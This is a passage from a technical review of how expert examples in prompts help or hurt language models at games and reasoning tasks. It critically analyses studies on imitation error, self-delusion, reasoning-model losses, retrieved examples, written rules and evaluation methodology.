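where |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers and n is the number of complete expert games. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task, once they had scaled the rewards to allow for length. Experts who randomise are harder to imitate, and good poker players do randomise. Without further conditions, quadratic growth can remain for them.

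These results are only an analogy for prompting. Ross and Bagnell's inequality holds for any fixed policy, including a model with a fixed prompt, if a "position" includes the whole history that the model sees. But their explanation of why errors build up assumes that the program learned everything from the expert's games, while a language model can also draw on its earlier training when a game leaves the expert's path. Foster and colleagues' result depends on a training procedure that doesn't take place when someone adds three games to a prompt. Both bounds also compare the learner with the expert, while a demonstration effect is the difference between a model's play with and without examples. A model could therefore fall far short of the expert and still benefit from the examples.

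Some prompt experiments do fit the analogy. Most models passed the *LMAct* copying test, where mistakes had no effect on later positions, but many played poorly in real games. Compounding errors could explain this gap, but so could the fact that the positions in the copying test also appeared word for word in the prompt. The two robot tasks in which GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 improved after seeing corrections fit the analogy better.

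### Information the expert had

An expert's moves can also depend on information that the model doesn't have. Suppose the expert in a set of poker examples could see both players' cards. It would fold a pair of kings against a pair of aces, but the examples would show only an expert folding a very strong hand. A model might infer that kings are weak. The same expert would call bets with poor hands when it could see that the opponent was bluffing, so hidden information can make a model too bold as well as too cautious.

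*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a further problem that arises once the model makes its own choices. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model that learns from these games therefore learns that whichever box the player opens contains the prize.

Now the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random, each with probability 1/2. If it then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that it chose correctly. In symbols, let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. For the expert's choices, P(θ = a | a) = 1. But the model's own choice carries no information about the prize, so the right probability is

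P(θ = a | do(a)) = P(θ = a) = 1/2,

where do(a) means that the model itself set the action. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion.

Their second example shows how it can prevent a model from learning from failure. The expert knows which of five options is best, but picks it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best option succeeds 75% of the time and each of the others 25%.

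Suppose the model tries option 3 and gets nothing. That result should multiply the odds that option 3 is the best, compared with any other given option, by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. But if the model mistakes its own choice for the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The odds therefore double with each failed attempt, making the model more confident in the option that failed.

Ortega and colleagues ran this policy three times for 20 rounds each, with option 1 always the best. In one run it chose option 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it won only five times. In another it mostly chose option 2, and in the third it settled on option 1. When they stopped the model from treating its own choices as evidence, it tried more options and mostly chose option 1 by the end of all three runs. Six short runs are too few to show how often this happens, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

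The problem is small when the position includes everything the expert's choice depends on. In tic-tac-toe and chess, the model gets the same board as the expert. A chess engine may have calculated many moves ahead, but a strong enough player could repeat the calculation from the board. So hidden information can't explain why examples failed to help in those two games.

The crosswords in *LMAct* are different, because the expert program had the answers. A model that imitates the program without having the answers could enter a guess and then treat the guessed letters as correct when solving the crossing words. This would produce related mistakes, but nobody seems to have checked the games for that pattern.

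Ortega and colleagues analysed models that learn to predict an expert's actions. Current language models also go through reinforcement learning on their own attempts, which may teach them to treat their own moves differently from an expert's. We can't tell whether they do from repetition alone, because the copying biases described in the previous section also make models repeat themselves. A better test would label each past move as the expert's or the model's own, and compare the results with those from an unlabelled history. If the labels helped only in games where the expert had information the model lacked, self-delusion would be a more likely explanation than copying.

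## Why examples can hinder models trained to reason

A reasoning model has already learned a method for working through problems, and a worked solution in the prompt can lead it to use a different and sometimes worse method. Most of the evidence for this comes from mathematics and question answering, not games. Some comes from chat models that explain their steps but weren't trained to reason at length.

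Tic-tac-toe shows how this could happen. In the position from the first section, a model with a bare prompt might try each free square in turn, notice that the corners lose, and choose an edge. If the prompt includes solved positions with one-line explanations, such as "X has two in a line, so O blocks", a model that imitates them will look for a line to block, find none, and perhaps answer without trying the squares, even though it knows as much about the game as before.

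*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model without chat training, describes a similar effect of length. Longer example solutions generally raised scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. On harder problems, the developers found that examples could limit how long the model reasoned, so they tested it using prompts without examples.

### Losses with closely matched solutions

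*From Harm to Help* (September 2025) tested five reasoning models. Three were Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The other two, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, were trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained that model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and then used reinforcement learning.

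For each test question, the researchers searched a bank of 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and put R1's full reasoning for them in the prompt. The examples were relevant, and two of the models had learned from reasoning in the same style. Yet all five models did worse on both tests than they did without examples. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, one example lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16 points and three examples by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and 4 to 8 with three.

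One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the smallest AIME loss is about two problems. The larger losses are hard to attribute to chance, but the length of the examples may explain some of them. An average AIME example contained 6,142 tokens of reasoning and 751 of final solution, so three would fill about 20,700 tokens. The researchers limited the context to 32,000 tokens. If that limit covered both the prompt and the reply, a model with three examples had only about 11,000 tokens left for its own reasoning, less than the 13,813 in R1's longest example. Length is less likely to explain the losses with one example, which would leave about 25,000 tokens free. The study had no control with filler text of equal length.

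A further test shows where some of the harm occurs. Let x be the question, D the examples, z the model's reasoning and y its answer. Then

p(z, y | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D),

so the examples can affect the reasoning, the final answer, or both. The researchers had two of the models write their reasoning with one example in the prompt, then removed the example before the models answered. Accuracy rose above that of the ordinary one-example prompt but stayed below that of the bare prompt. So the example seems to have done some harm at the answering stage, and the remaining loss probably came from the reasoning.

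### The digits 1 to 8

*From Harm to Help* describes two ways the reasoning went wrong. In the first, a model treated a similar-looking example as the same problem and reused its steps, a form of the surface copying described earlier. In the second, it failed to find and apply a useful method from the example.

The paper illustrates the first failure with two problems about the digits 1 to 8. The example problem asks for two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its reasoning splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The test problem concerns eight-digit numbers that use each digit once and are divisible by 22. The model carried over the idea of two groups and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. The paper treats this as a mistake caused by the example.

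But the conclusion is correct, as a short calculation shows:

1. A number is divisible by 11 if the sum of its digits in odd positions, A, and the sum in even positions, B, differ by a multiple of 11 (possibly 0).
2. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36, so A + B = 36. Since 36 is even, A − B must be even too, which leaves 0, 22 or −22 as possible differences.
3. A difference of 22 in either direction would require sums of 29 and 7. Four different digits add up to at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so this is impossible.
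4. Therefore A = B = 18.

The model left out the other condition, which is that a number divisible by 22 must also be even and so end in 2, 4, 6 or 8. Only 2,304 of the 4,608 arrangements with equal sums end in an even digit, so leaving out this condition would double the count.

The borrowed idea suits the test problem better than it suits the example. If the two four-digit numbers use each digit once, the closest pair is 5123 and 4876, whose digits add up to 11 and 25. The model's solution is therefore incomplete rather than based on a false step. The example may have led the model to overlook the last digit, but it might have overlooked it without the example too.

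The paper's cases of the second failure are more convincing. In one, the test problem is about choosing from 16 chairs in a row so that no chosen chair has both neighbours chosen. This allows chairs 1 and 2 but not 1, 2 and 3. The example showed how to turn a seating rule into a list of forbidden neighbouring pairs. The model didn't write out such a list for the new rule and wrongly concluded that no two chosen chairs could be next to each other. In another case, the example showed how to find the distance a particle travels before it decays, including a correction for time dilation. The test problem needed the same steps, but the model skipped the correction.

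### The proposed remedy

*From Harm to Help* proposes a remedy in which the model first compares the example problem with the new one and notes which methods should carry over. It then solves the new problem using these notes but not the example's reasoning. A longer version adds rounds in which the model criticises and revises its work.

These steps take extra computation, which can raise scores by itself, so the researchers compared the remedy with majority voting, in which a model solves the problem several times from a bare prompt and gives its most common answer. The table shows percentage accuracy on AIME 2025.

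| Model | Bare prompt | Remedy | Vote of 3 | Remedy with revision | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

The remedy scored 4 to 6 points higher than the bare prompt, but its lead over a vote among three answers was less than one problem. The version with revision scored lower than a vote among 32 answers for all three models on AIME, though it scored higher for two of them on GPQA. These scores are also slightly inflated, because each comes from whichever of the three revision rounds worked best for that model. The remedy seems to avoid most of the harm, but there is little evidence that the examples add much beyond the extra computation.

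### Guidance and distraction

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a more general explanation in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. Examples guide a model towards step-by-step solutions, but they also distract it by making it adapt to an unfamiliar style, follow a format and process extra context. A model that already writes good solutions gains little from the guidance but is still distracted.

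The researchers tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Mistral had tuned one of them, Mathstral-7B, for mathematics. The examples were either solutions from the dataset or correct solutions that the model had written for other problems. In some tests, the researchers also started the model's reply with "Let's think step by step". The table shows accuracy in percent, using the best result from 1 to 16 examples.

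| Model | Bare prompt | Dataset solutions | Own solutions | Bare prompt, step by step | Own solutions, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 74.2 | 83.6 | 86.1 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 87.6 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 81.4 | 84.4 |

Mathstral lost almost 10 points when the examples in its prompt were the dataset's solutions, and almost nothing when they were its own. So the harm came mainly from the style or content of the dataset's solutions rather than from having examples in the prompt. Qwen's loss was much smaller. The paper's text gives a wider gap for Qwen, but that figure leaves out the best result in the paper's table.

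Llama gained from guidance because it sometimes answered before working anything out. In a problem about mixing drinks, it first gave the wrong answer, 16 litres, then reached the correct 15 partway through, but finally returned to 16. Examples of step-by-step work raised its score by 13 points, and the short phrase raised it slightly more.

The study also shows that examples can raise a model's score by changing how it formats its answers, even when its solutions don't improve. With one dataset example, Qwen scored 3.0% when the scoring program looked for the dataset's answer format, because 96.5% of its replies had no valid answer in that format. When the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer, the same solutions scored 86.9%. With 16 examples, the first score rose to 81.1% and the second fell to 84.5%. An evaluator who saw only the first score would conclude that the examples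 had taught the model arithmetic.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a similar fault in a widely used scoring program. The program took the last number in a reply as the answer, although the model had been instructed to put its answer in a box. After they fixed this, prompts without examples scored higher than prompts with them. They then compared seven ways of choosing eight examples, using GSM8K and a harder set of 5,000 competition problems. For recent chat models such as Qwen2.5, examples rarely improved on a bare instruction to reason step by step. Example solutions by DeepSeek-R1 worked better than ordinary ones but still gave little or no gain over the bare instruction. Examples did help older or very small models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B.

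Cheng and colleagues conclude that examples mainly teach strong models the output format, and that the models ignore most of the content. When they replaced every word of the examples with "XXX", most scores barely changed. But similar scores don't prove that a model ignored its examples, because many individual answers can change while the total stays about the same. Llama 3.1 8B got 92 GSM8K problems wrong only with the bare prompt and another 91 wrong only with eight examples. Adding the examples therefore changed the result on 183 of 1,319 problems, but changed the total by only one. Some of these changes might have occurred with any alteration to the prompt.

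The researchers also point out that the model's attention weights on the examples were low. This is weak evidence, because in Ovcharov's classification tests, the share of attention a model gave to its examples was unrelated to how much they helped.

### Altered rules for a penalty shootout

Different models lost the most from examples in a task closer to games. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models the rules and commentary of a penalty shootout and asked who had won. The models only had to count the score and didn't play. One set of rules was normal, and six others changed something, for example by awarding a point for each miss. For each set, every model answered 100 questions with a bare prompt and 100 with three solved questions in the prompt. The table averages the results over all seven sets for eight of the models.

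| Model | Bare prompt | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 74% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 Euryale 70B | 83% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 98% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100% | 92% |
| Nemotron Ultra 253B | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98% | 99% |

Qwen2.5-72B's score did not fall, and GPT-4.1 mini's barely fell. The two models with the lowest starting scores lost the most. However, the comparison is unfair to the few-shot prompts, because their questions came from the half that models had most often answered wrongly. If all of Gemma's errors with the bare prompt had been in that half, it would have scored about 47% there without examples. Up to 26 points of its 38-point drop could therefore come from harder questions.

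The same problem can't easily explain the drop in the score of DeepSeek-R1-0528, one of two reasoning models in the test. It answered all 700 questions correctly with bare prompts and 645 with examples. Albright and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the models were unfamiliar with the layout of the examples. Or the examples may have led models to skip the counting. The instructions asked for reasoning, but if the example answers gave only the winner, they would have shown how to answer without it. Comparing the lengths of replies with and without examples would test this.

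### What developers advise

According to *From Harm to Help*, DeepSeek reported when it released R1 that the model was sensitive to its prompt and that ordinary worked examples might lower its scores, so the company evaluated it without them. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) firmly advises against few-shot prompts, on the grounds that they make R1 worse at complex tasks.

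OpenAI's advice is less strict. Its 2025 guidance for reasoning models, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, was to try a prompt without examples first and add some if needed, for instance when the output has more complex requirements. A general OpenAI help page also advises trying a prompt without examples before adding any, and recommends examples for showing the desired format.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* is more favourable to examples. In March 2026, it called them one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of Claude's output, and said that a few good ones improve accuracy. It also recommended varying them so that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns.

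These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because most of the praise for examples is about format, while DeepSeek's warning is about scores on tests that require reasoning. None of the advice covers examples of expert moves in a game, which usually show both the format and the strategy.

### Do examples hurt stronger models more?

The drops in reasoning models' scores do not by themselves show that examples become more harmful as models get stronger. If a model scores perfectly without examples, adding them can lower its score but can't raise it. The evidence also differs depending on whether "stronger" means having a higher starting score, being larger or newer, or having been trained to reason.

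The evidence is mixed on whether models that score higher without examples lose more when given them. In the breadth-first search game, the open models with the highest starting scores lost the most, but GPT-4 Turbo started even higher and lost nothing. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) also found mixed results when five models sorted news articles by topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest starting score, 0.91, and fell to 0.64 with two examples. Gemini Flash Lite started almost as high, at 0.89, and rose to 0.92.

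Model size doesn't reliably predict harm either. *GRAD* (2025) used a trained model to write the examples and found that larger Qwen2.5 models used them better than smaller ones. Small models can also do much worse after very few examples. In Rostami's image tests, the first example alone caused 86–100% of the total performance drop in three small models whose answers stayed well formed.

Newer models can still benefit from examples. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Terra on tracking positions in an abstract network. The model improved substantially with examples and passed 80% accuracy with 32 of them. But it ran with reasoning switched off and replies limited to 16 tokens, so the result doesn't show how examples affect a current model that is allowed to reason.

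Training to reason is the most likely of these to matter, but examples sometimes help even models trained this way. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had R1 sort product reviews into five levels of approval. R1's accuracy rose from 76.8% without examples to 91.3% with 30. The examples could show where one level ends and the next begins, which reasoning alone would not reveal. In *LMAct*, o1-mini and o1-preview also improved at tic-tac-toe with more expert games in the prompt. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) argues more broadly that examples improve reasoning models' performance and reduce overthinking.

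The evidence supports the narrower claim that examples tend to help when they supply information the model lacks and can't work out. When the model already has a good method, examples add little and may keep the model from using it. A stronger model will more often have a good method already, but its losses from examples won't necessarily be larger.

A game experiment could test the claim with a model that can either reason or answer directly, such as Qwen3. The experiment could use late Connect Four positions, which have few enough continuations for an exact minimax check. For each of the two modes, the evaluator would choose positions that the model solves about half the time with a bare prompt, so that adding examples could raise or lower its score. The evaluator would then measure the bare prompt again with fresh attempts, since luck affects which positions qualify.

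The few-shot prompt would add expert moves with short explanations, and a third prompt would add filler of the same length. The model would need the same room for its reply in all three. The quantity to measure is

[J(k) − J(0)] with reasoning − [J(k) − J(0)] without reasoning.

A negative value would mean that examples helped less, or hurt more, when the model reasoned. Repeating the test with larger models would show whether the losses grow with size.

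The model's written reasoning could help show why the examples worsen its play. If they displace its usual method, it should consider fewer moves or stop looking ahead sooner than it does with filler text. If it considers just as many moves but still chooses worse ones, the examples may instead have taught it a wrong rule.

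## Other ways to put expert knowledge into a prompt

When expert examples make a model play worse, the cause could be the expert's knowledge or the form in which the prompt presents it. The three solved tic-tac-toe positions from the first section might lead a model to take a losing corner. A written rule such as "When X holds two opposite corners and you hold the centre, take an edge" could prevent this. But this rule covers the current position and the examples don't, so better play could come from the rule's content rather than its form.

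An experiment needs at least three prompts to separate the effect of the expert examples' form from that of their content: one without expert knowledge, one with a fixed set of examples, and one that presents the same knowledge in another way. If the fixed examples lowered the score and the other version raised it, the form of the examples would be the likely problem. Of the four experiments reported in detail below, only one included all three kinds of prompt, and in that one the fixed example helped.

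### Examples chosen for the task at hand

That experiment used AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as sending emails and making payments in nine simulated apps. AppWorld isn't a game, but its tasks also require a long series of actions. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o attempt 147 practice tasks. A program checked the results, and each correct solution became available as an example for attempts at the remaining tasks. GPT-4o eventually solved 141 of the 147.

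For each test task, the researchers then found the practice task with the most similar wording and put the full record of its solution in the prompt. The table gives results for 168 test tasks.

| Examples in the prompt | Tasks solved | Solved in repeated runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 21.9 |
| One fixed, handwritten | 50.6% | 40.5% | 14.6 |
| One of GPT-4o's own, picked at random | 58.9% | 43.5% | 14.8 |
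| One of GPT-4o's own, most similar | 64.0% | 57.1% | 13.4 |
| Two of GPT-4o's own, chosen as a pair | 65.8% | 61.3% | 11.5 |

Choosing a similar task accounted for a small part of the improvement. The handwritten example added 15.5 points, and replacing it with a random solution by GPT-4o added another 8.3. Picking the most similar task added 5.1 more, or 2.1 with a different measure of similarity. Similarity improved consistency more, raising the share of tasks solved in repeated runs from 43.5% to 57.1%.

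GPT-4o's own solutions helped it more than the handwritten example did. This fits the results of Pushkin and colleagues, whose mathematics model also did better with its own solutions. However, the handwritten example was also simplified, and that, rather than who wrote it, may be why it helped less.

Even the fixed example raised the score, so the experiment can't show whether better-chosen examples would prevent the harm seen in some games. Its random examples also worked far better than the mismatched ones did in ALFWorld, perhaps because any AppWorld solution shows the model something useful about operating the apps.

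The model has to process full solutions again at every step, so each extra one added roughly 100,000 tokens per task. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tried short snippets. At each step, a program compared the model's latest written thought with the thoughts in the stored solutions. It then added up to two matching steps to the end of the prompt, each with the step that followed it, and removed them after the model's next action.

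Snippets generally raised scores with little overhead, but they didn't help when the prompt already had two well-chosen full solutions. The success rate stayed at 65.8%, and on a harder set of tasks with unfamiliar apps it fell from 38.7% to 38.2%. In a long game such as chess, snippets could replace whole episodes with a few positions like the current one. No one has tried them on the *LMAct* tasks, where long demonstrations sometimes hurt performance.

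### More examples when the model is uncertain

A model that already knows what to do may not need examples, so a harness could add them mainly when the model seems unsure. Banfi and Gamage (2026), in *LLMs for Game Theory*, tested this in tic-tac-toe with LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023. Their method has three steps:

1. Store about 20% of all possible boards, each with the best move according to minimax.
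2. Train a small neural network to turn each board into a short list of numbers, so that boards with the same best move get similar lists.
3. Retrieve the stored boards most similar to the current one and put them in the prompt with their best moves.

The number of boards retrieved is

k = min(k_max, ⌈k₀ + αH⌉),

where k₀ is a base number, k_max is the most that will fit, and α sets how strongly uncertainty counts. H is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is certain. Because k₀ applies even then, a confident model still sees some examples, and uncertainty only adds more.

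On 500 boards, higher entropy tended to go with worse moves (rank correlation −0.47). Entropy is therefore a usable but rough signal. It can also be high when several moves are equally good, as on an empty board.

The scores below are wins minus losses, as a percentage of 100 games.

| Reasoning before the move | No examples | Constant number | More when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −11.6 | −5.2 | −2.8 |
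| One imagined line of play | −8.2 | −2.6 | −0.1 |
| Vote among several lines | −7.5 | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| Tree of possible moves | −2.7 | +4.5 | +9.8 |
| Extra lines when uncertain | −4.1 | +3.8 | +9.5 |

The paper's main claim is an improvement from −11.6 to +9.5, but this combines the examples with extra reasoning. Without reasoning, the examples raised the score only to −2.8. Over 100 games, that 8.8-point gain could be chance. Chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because the order of the three columns is the same in every row. The number of games is also uncertain, because wins minus losses over 100 games must be a whole number, and these scores are not.

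The gain also doesn't show that the model learned strategy. The network in step 2 learned from the solver's answers, so the boards it retrieves will often have the same best move as the current one. A model that repeated the most common answer in its examples would often be right, even though such copying can ruin play when the examples are fixed. About one board in five is also in the store, and the published method doesn't stop the harness from retrieving the current board along with its answer.

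The sample prompt in the paper contains an error that shows the opposite risk. With the squares numbered as in the first section, its example has X on 1, 3 and 5 and O on 2, 4 and 9. X can win at 7, but the example gives the best move as 9, which O already holds. X can also win at 7 in the current position, but there 9 is free, so a model that copied the example's answer would make a legal move and miss the win. The error may be confined to this sample, but if it also affected the stored boards, the examples were worse than they should have been.

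Banfi and Gamage compared their method with a bare prompt, but apparently not with a prompt that used the same examples for every position. Their "fixed-size" condition seems to retrieve a constant number of boards, chosen separately for each position. The results therefore suggest that retrieved examples helped this model, but not that they helped more than unchanging examples would have.

### Rules that depend on the position

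Expert knowledge can also be written as rules. A complete poker manual would be long, and most of it would be irrelevant to any one decision. *PokerSkill*, from May 2026, uses an ordinary program to find the relevant parts. The program classifies the player's hand, the shared cards and the betting so far, then looks up advice that experienced players wrote for that situation. The advice covers about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand. The program also gives the model a short list of reasonable actions to choose from.

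Part of the advice is a budget for betting, which prevents a player from betting a moderate hand as if it were a great one. The remaining budget is

B(h, c) − Σ w(aₜ),

where B(h, c) is the starting budget for hand class h in context c, and w(aₜ) is the weight of each earlier bet, which grows with its size relative to the pot. A pair made with the highest shared card, plus the best possible side card, starts with a budget of 3 in an ordinary pot. A separate budget limits how many of the opponent's bets the hand can call.

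The researchers tested the method in two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em against GTOWizard, a strong poker program. The table gives results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. Every result with the rules comes from at least 5,000 hands.

| Player | General prompt | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
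| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| Rules without a language model | – | −132 ± 19 |

All three models lost less with the rules. The paper's table labels the ± values as one standard error, but an appendix refers to 95% intervals. If they are standard errors, the improvements for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are unlikely to be due to chance, but the one for Opus 4.7 could be.

The last row is a control that tests the rules alone, with the language model replaced by a program that always takes the first action on the list. This program did as well as GPT-5.5 with a general prompt. GPT-5.5 with the rules clearly did better than the program. The two Claude models with the rules led the program by 52 and 45, which could be chance, so it is unclear how much the models' own choices added.

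It is also hard to tell which part of the method helped. With a general prompt, Opus 4.6 once held a seven and a four, with two more fours among the shared cards, and wrote that it held a king and a queen. A correct label for the hand would fix that mistake without teaching any strategy. The list of actions can leave the model no choice. In one hand printed in the paper, the list at one point contained only "check", and the GPT model checked. On the next card it could choose a large bluff, a small bet or a check, and it bet three-quarters of the pot as a bluff.

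*PokerSkill* compares the rules with a general prompt but not with examples of expert hands. Its gains show that a combination of labels, advice and restrictions can help current models, but not that rules work better than examples. A direct comparison would include the labels and the list of actions in every prompt, then add the written advice to one, expert hands from similar situations to another, and nothing to a third.

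### Advice written by the model

A model can also write its own advice after studying finished games. In *Introspective Tips* (2023), an early example, a language model read records of play, including an expert's, and condensed them into short tips for later prompts. Tips are shorter than the game records and contain fewer moves to copy. But a model that infers the wrong rule from an expert's moves could write that rule as a tip.

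Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMO*, turned this into a search for better prompts. The knowledge comes from the model's own games, so the experiment tests written advice but not expert knowledge. It works in rounds:

1. Eight versions of the prompt each play 50 games against the same model with its ordinary prompt.
2. A rating system estimates each version's skill μ and the uncertainty σ of that estimate, and ranks the versions by μ − σ. This keeps a version from winning the round through a few lucky games.
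3. The model reviews some of the games and writes down lessons, which go into a shared store. It merges similar lessons and deletes contradictory ones.
4. The best versions survive. New ones come from random changes of playing style or from edits based on the stored lessons.

Five rounds take 2,000 games, which any comparison with a single bare prompt should take into account. Across five text games, GPT-4o-mini's average win rate against three other models rose from about 25% to 49.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 20.9% to 44.3%. The next table gives GPT-4o-mini's win rates for each game. The middle column shows its results with tree-of-thought, an instruction to explore several lines of reasoning, and no lessons from earlier games.

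| Game | Ordinary prompt | Tree-of-thought | Improved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading resources | 31.3% | 26.3% | 54.9% |
| Splitting two dollars | 32.2% | 27.0% | 52.4% |
| Kuhn poker | 39.1% | 51.7% | 55.6% |
| Briscola (a card game) | 0.3% | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| SimpleTak (connecting two edges of a board) | 21.4% | 23.8% | 41.8% |

The largest gain, in Briscola, is probably weak evidence about stored knowledge, because tree-of-thought raised the win rate just as much without any lessons. The ordinary prompt's win rate of 0.3% also suggests a basic problem, such as illegal or badly formatted moves. In the two negotiation games and SimpleTak, the improved prompt did much better than tree-of-thought, so the search probably found something more useful in those games.

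Xie and colleagues also tested the method with parts switched off in three of the games. The average win rate was 23.8% with the ordinary prompt, 27.1% with the tournament but no stored lessons, 34.2% with lessons but no tournament, and 48.1% with both. They conclude that the stored lessons are the most important part, though nearly all the gain from lessons alone came from Briscola, where the win rate rose from 0.3% to 26.3%. In the other two games it rose by only two or three points.

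Much of the lessons' benefit may come from general guidance, such as following the required format and thinking about the opponent's reply. A prompt developed on SimpleTak raised GPT-4o-mini's win rate in Kuhn poker to 65.0%, compared with 57.2% for a prompt developed on Kuhn poker itself. A prompt developed on splitting two dollars raised the win rate in SimpleTak to 47.8%, compared with 30.7% for SimpleTak's own. Each figure comes from 50 games, so the differences between prompts are uncertain. But SimpleTak is about connecting the edges of a board, so a player can't learn from it when to bluff with a jack in Kuhn poker.

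Written advice can also do harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite won more often in all three games tested when the researchers gave it GPT-4o-mini's improved prompts. Grok 4 Fast, with its reasoning mode off, started from a higher average. With the same prompts, it gained 23.3 points at splitting two dollars but lost 8 points in Briscola and 6 in Kuhn poker, where it had already played well. Xie and colleagues suggest that the advice conflicted with Grok's own strategies. The two losses are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, they resemble the losses that some capable models suffer with expert examples, and replacing examples with advice doesn't remove the risk. In Frogger, o3-mini's score also fell after it added its own written advice to the prompt.

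The study tests a bare prompt as a control but no prompt with fixed expert examples. One of the competing methods, MIPRO, could add up to three moves to the prompt, but these came from the model's own games, not an expert's. Its average for GPT-4o-mini was 36.7%, but the results don't separate prompts with these moves from prompts without them.

### Stored experience and changes to the harness

A harness can keep records of earlier play and bring them back in later games, as in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (August 2026). With the paper's minimax scoring, an evaluator can tell whether a model chooses better moves or only makes fewer illegal ones. To find out whether the form of the stored records matters, the evaluator would also need to show the model a fixed set of records from the same games, because a gain could come simply from having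 any examples.

*DemoEvolve* (May 2026) uses demonstrations to revise the harness. Suppose expert tic-tac-toe games show O blocking whenever X has two in a line. A revised harness could then list every such threat next to the board. The model would no longer have to find threats in the drawing, and the prompt wouldn't need to include expert moves for it to copy.

This doesn't guarantee a good result, because whoever revises the harness can also learn the wrong rule. They might conclude from the three corner moves in the first section that the harness should list free corners first, which would push the model towards the losing squares in every game. To separate the effects of the revision and the expert examples, an evaluator would test both the old and new harness with and without the same examples in the prompt. If the new harness scored better than the old one without examples, that would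 show that the revision helped, but not that examples in the prompt were harmful.

### Instructions against passive play

A short instruction can change a model's style of play without any examples, stored games or new software. In the board game Diplomacy, players compete for territory in Europe, and an order to "hold" leaves a unit where it is. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), holds at first made up 58.9% of a model's orders. Successive changes to the instructions reduced that share to around 25%.

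Fewer holds don't necessarily mean better play, because a unit sometimes has a good reason to hold, such as defending an important territory. But the result shows that a model can play passively with no expert examples to imitate, and that instructions can reduce this passivity. An evaluator testing the conservative-heuristic hypothesis who looked only at games played with cautious expert examples might therefore blame the examples for a habit the model already had.

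A test could have the model play with and without cautious expert examples, and in each case with and without an instruction to take reasonable risks. If the examples increased the share of holds only when the instruction was missing, their effect would be easy to correct by adding it. The evaluator would also need to check the quality of the moves, since instructions can backfire, as an instruction to play safely did with Claude 3.5 Haiku in Ludo.

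## Measuring and comparing prompted agents

A game score depends on the model, the prompt and the harness. Elicitation includes the wording of the prompt, but the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also counts methods such as generating several answers and keeping the best, or having copies of a model criticise each other. The harness affects the score because it controls how much of the game's history stays in the prompt, limits the length of replies and handles illegal moves.

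### What one score can show

Let J(m, c) be the average score of model m with one combination c of prompt and harness. If the evaluator decides in advance which combinations are fair, the best the model can do is the largest J(m, c) among them. A score from one of these combinations can exceed that maximum only by luck, so it gives only a lower estimate of what the model can do. For example, a model that wins 30% of its games with three expert examples in the prompt might win 50% with a bare prompt or with other examples.

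The gap can be large. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

A score can also overstate what the model does by itself, because a harness can do part of the player's work. If the harness listed only the optimal moves, any model that picked from the list would play perfectly. The poker rules in the previous section came close to this when "check" was the only action listed. So the evaluator has to say which kinds of help count as fair before comparing scores.

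### A test of the demonstration effect

To measure the demonstration effect, the evaluator should change the examples and nothing else. The late Connect Four positions suggested earlier would suit this test, which needs five precautions:

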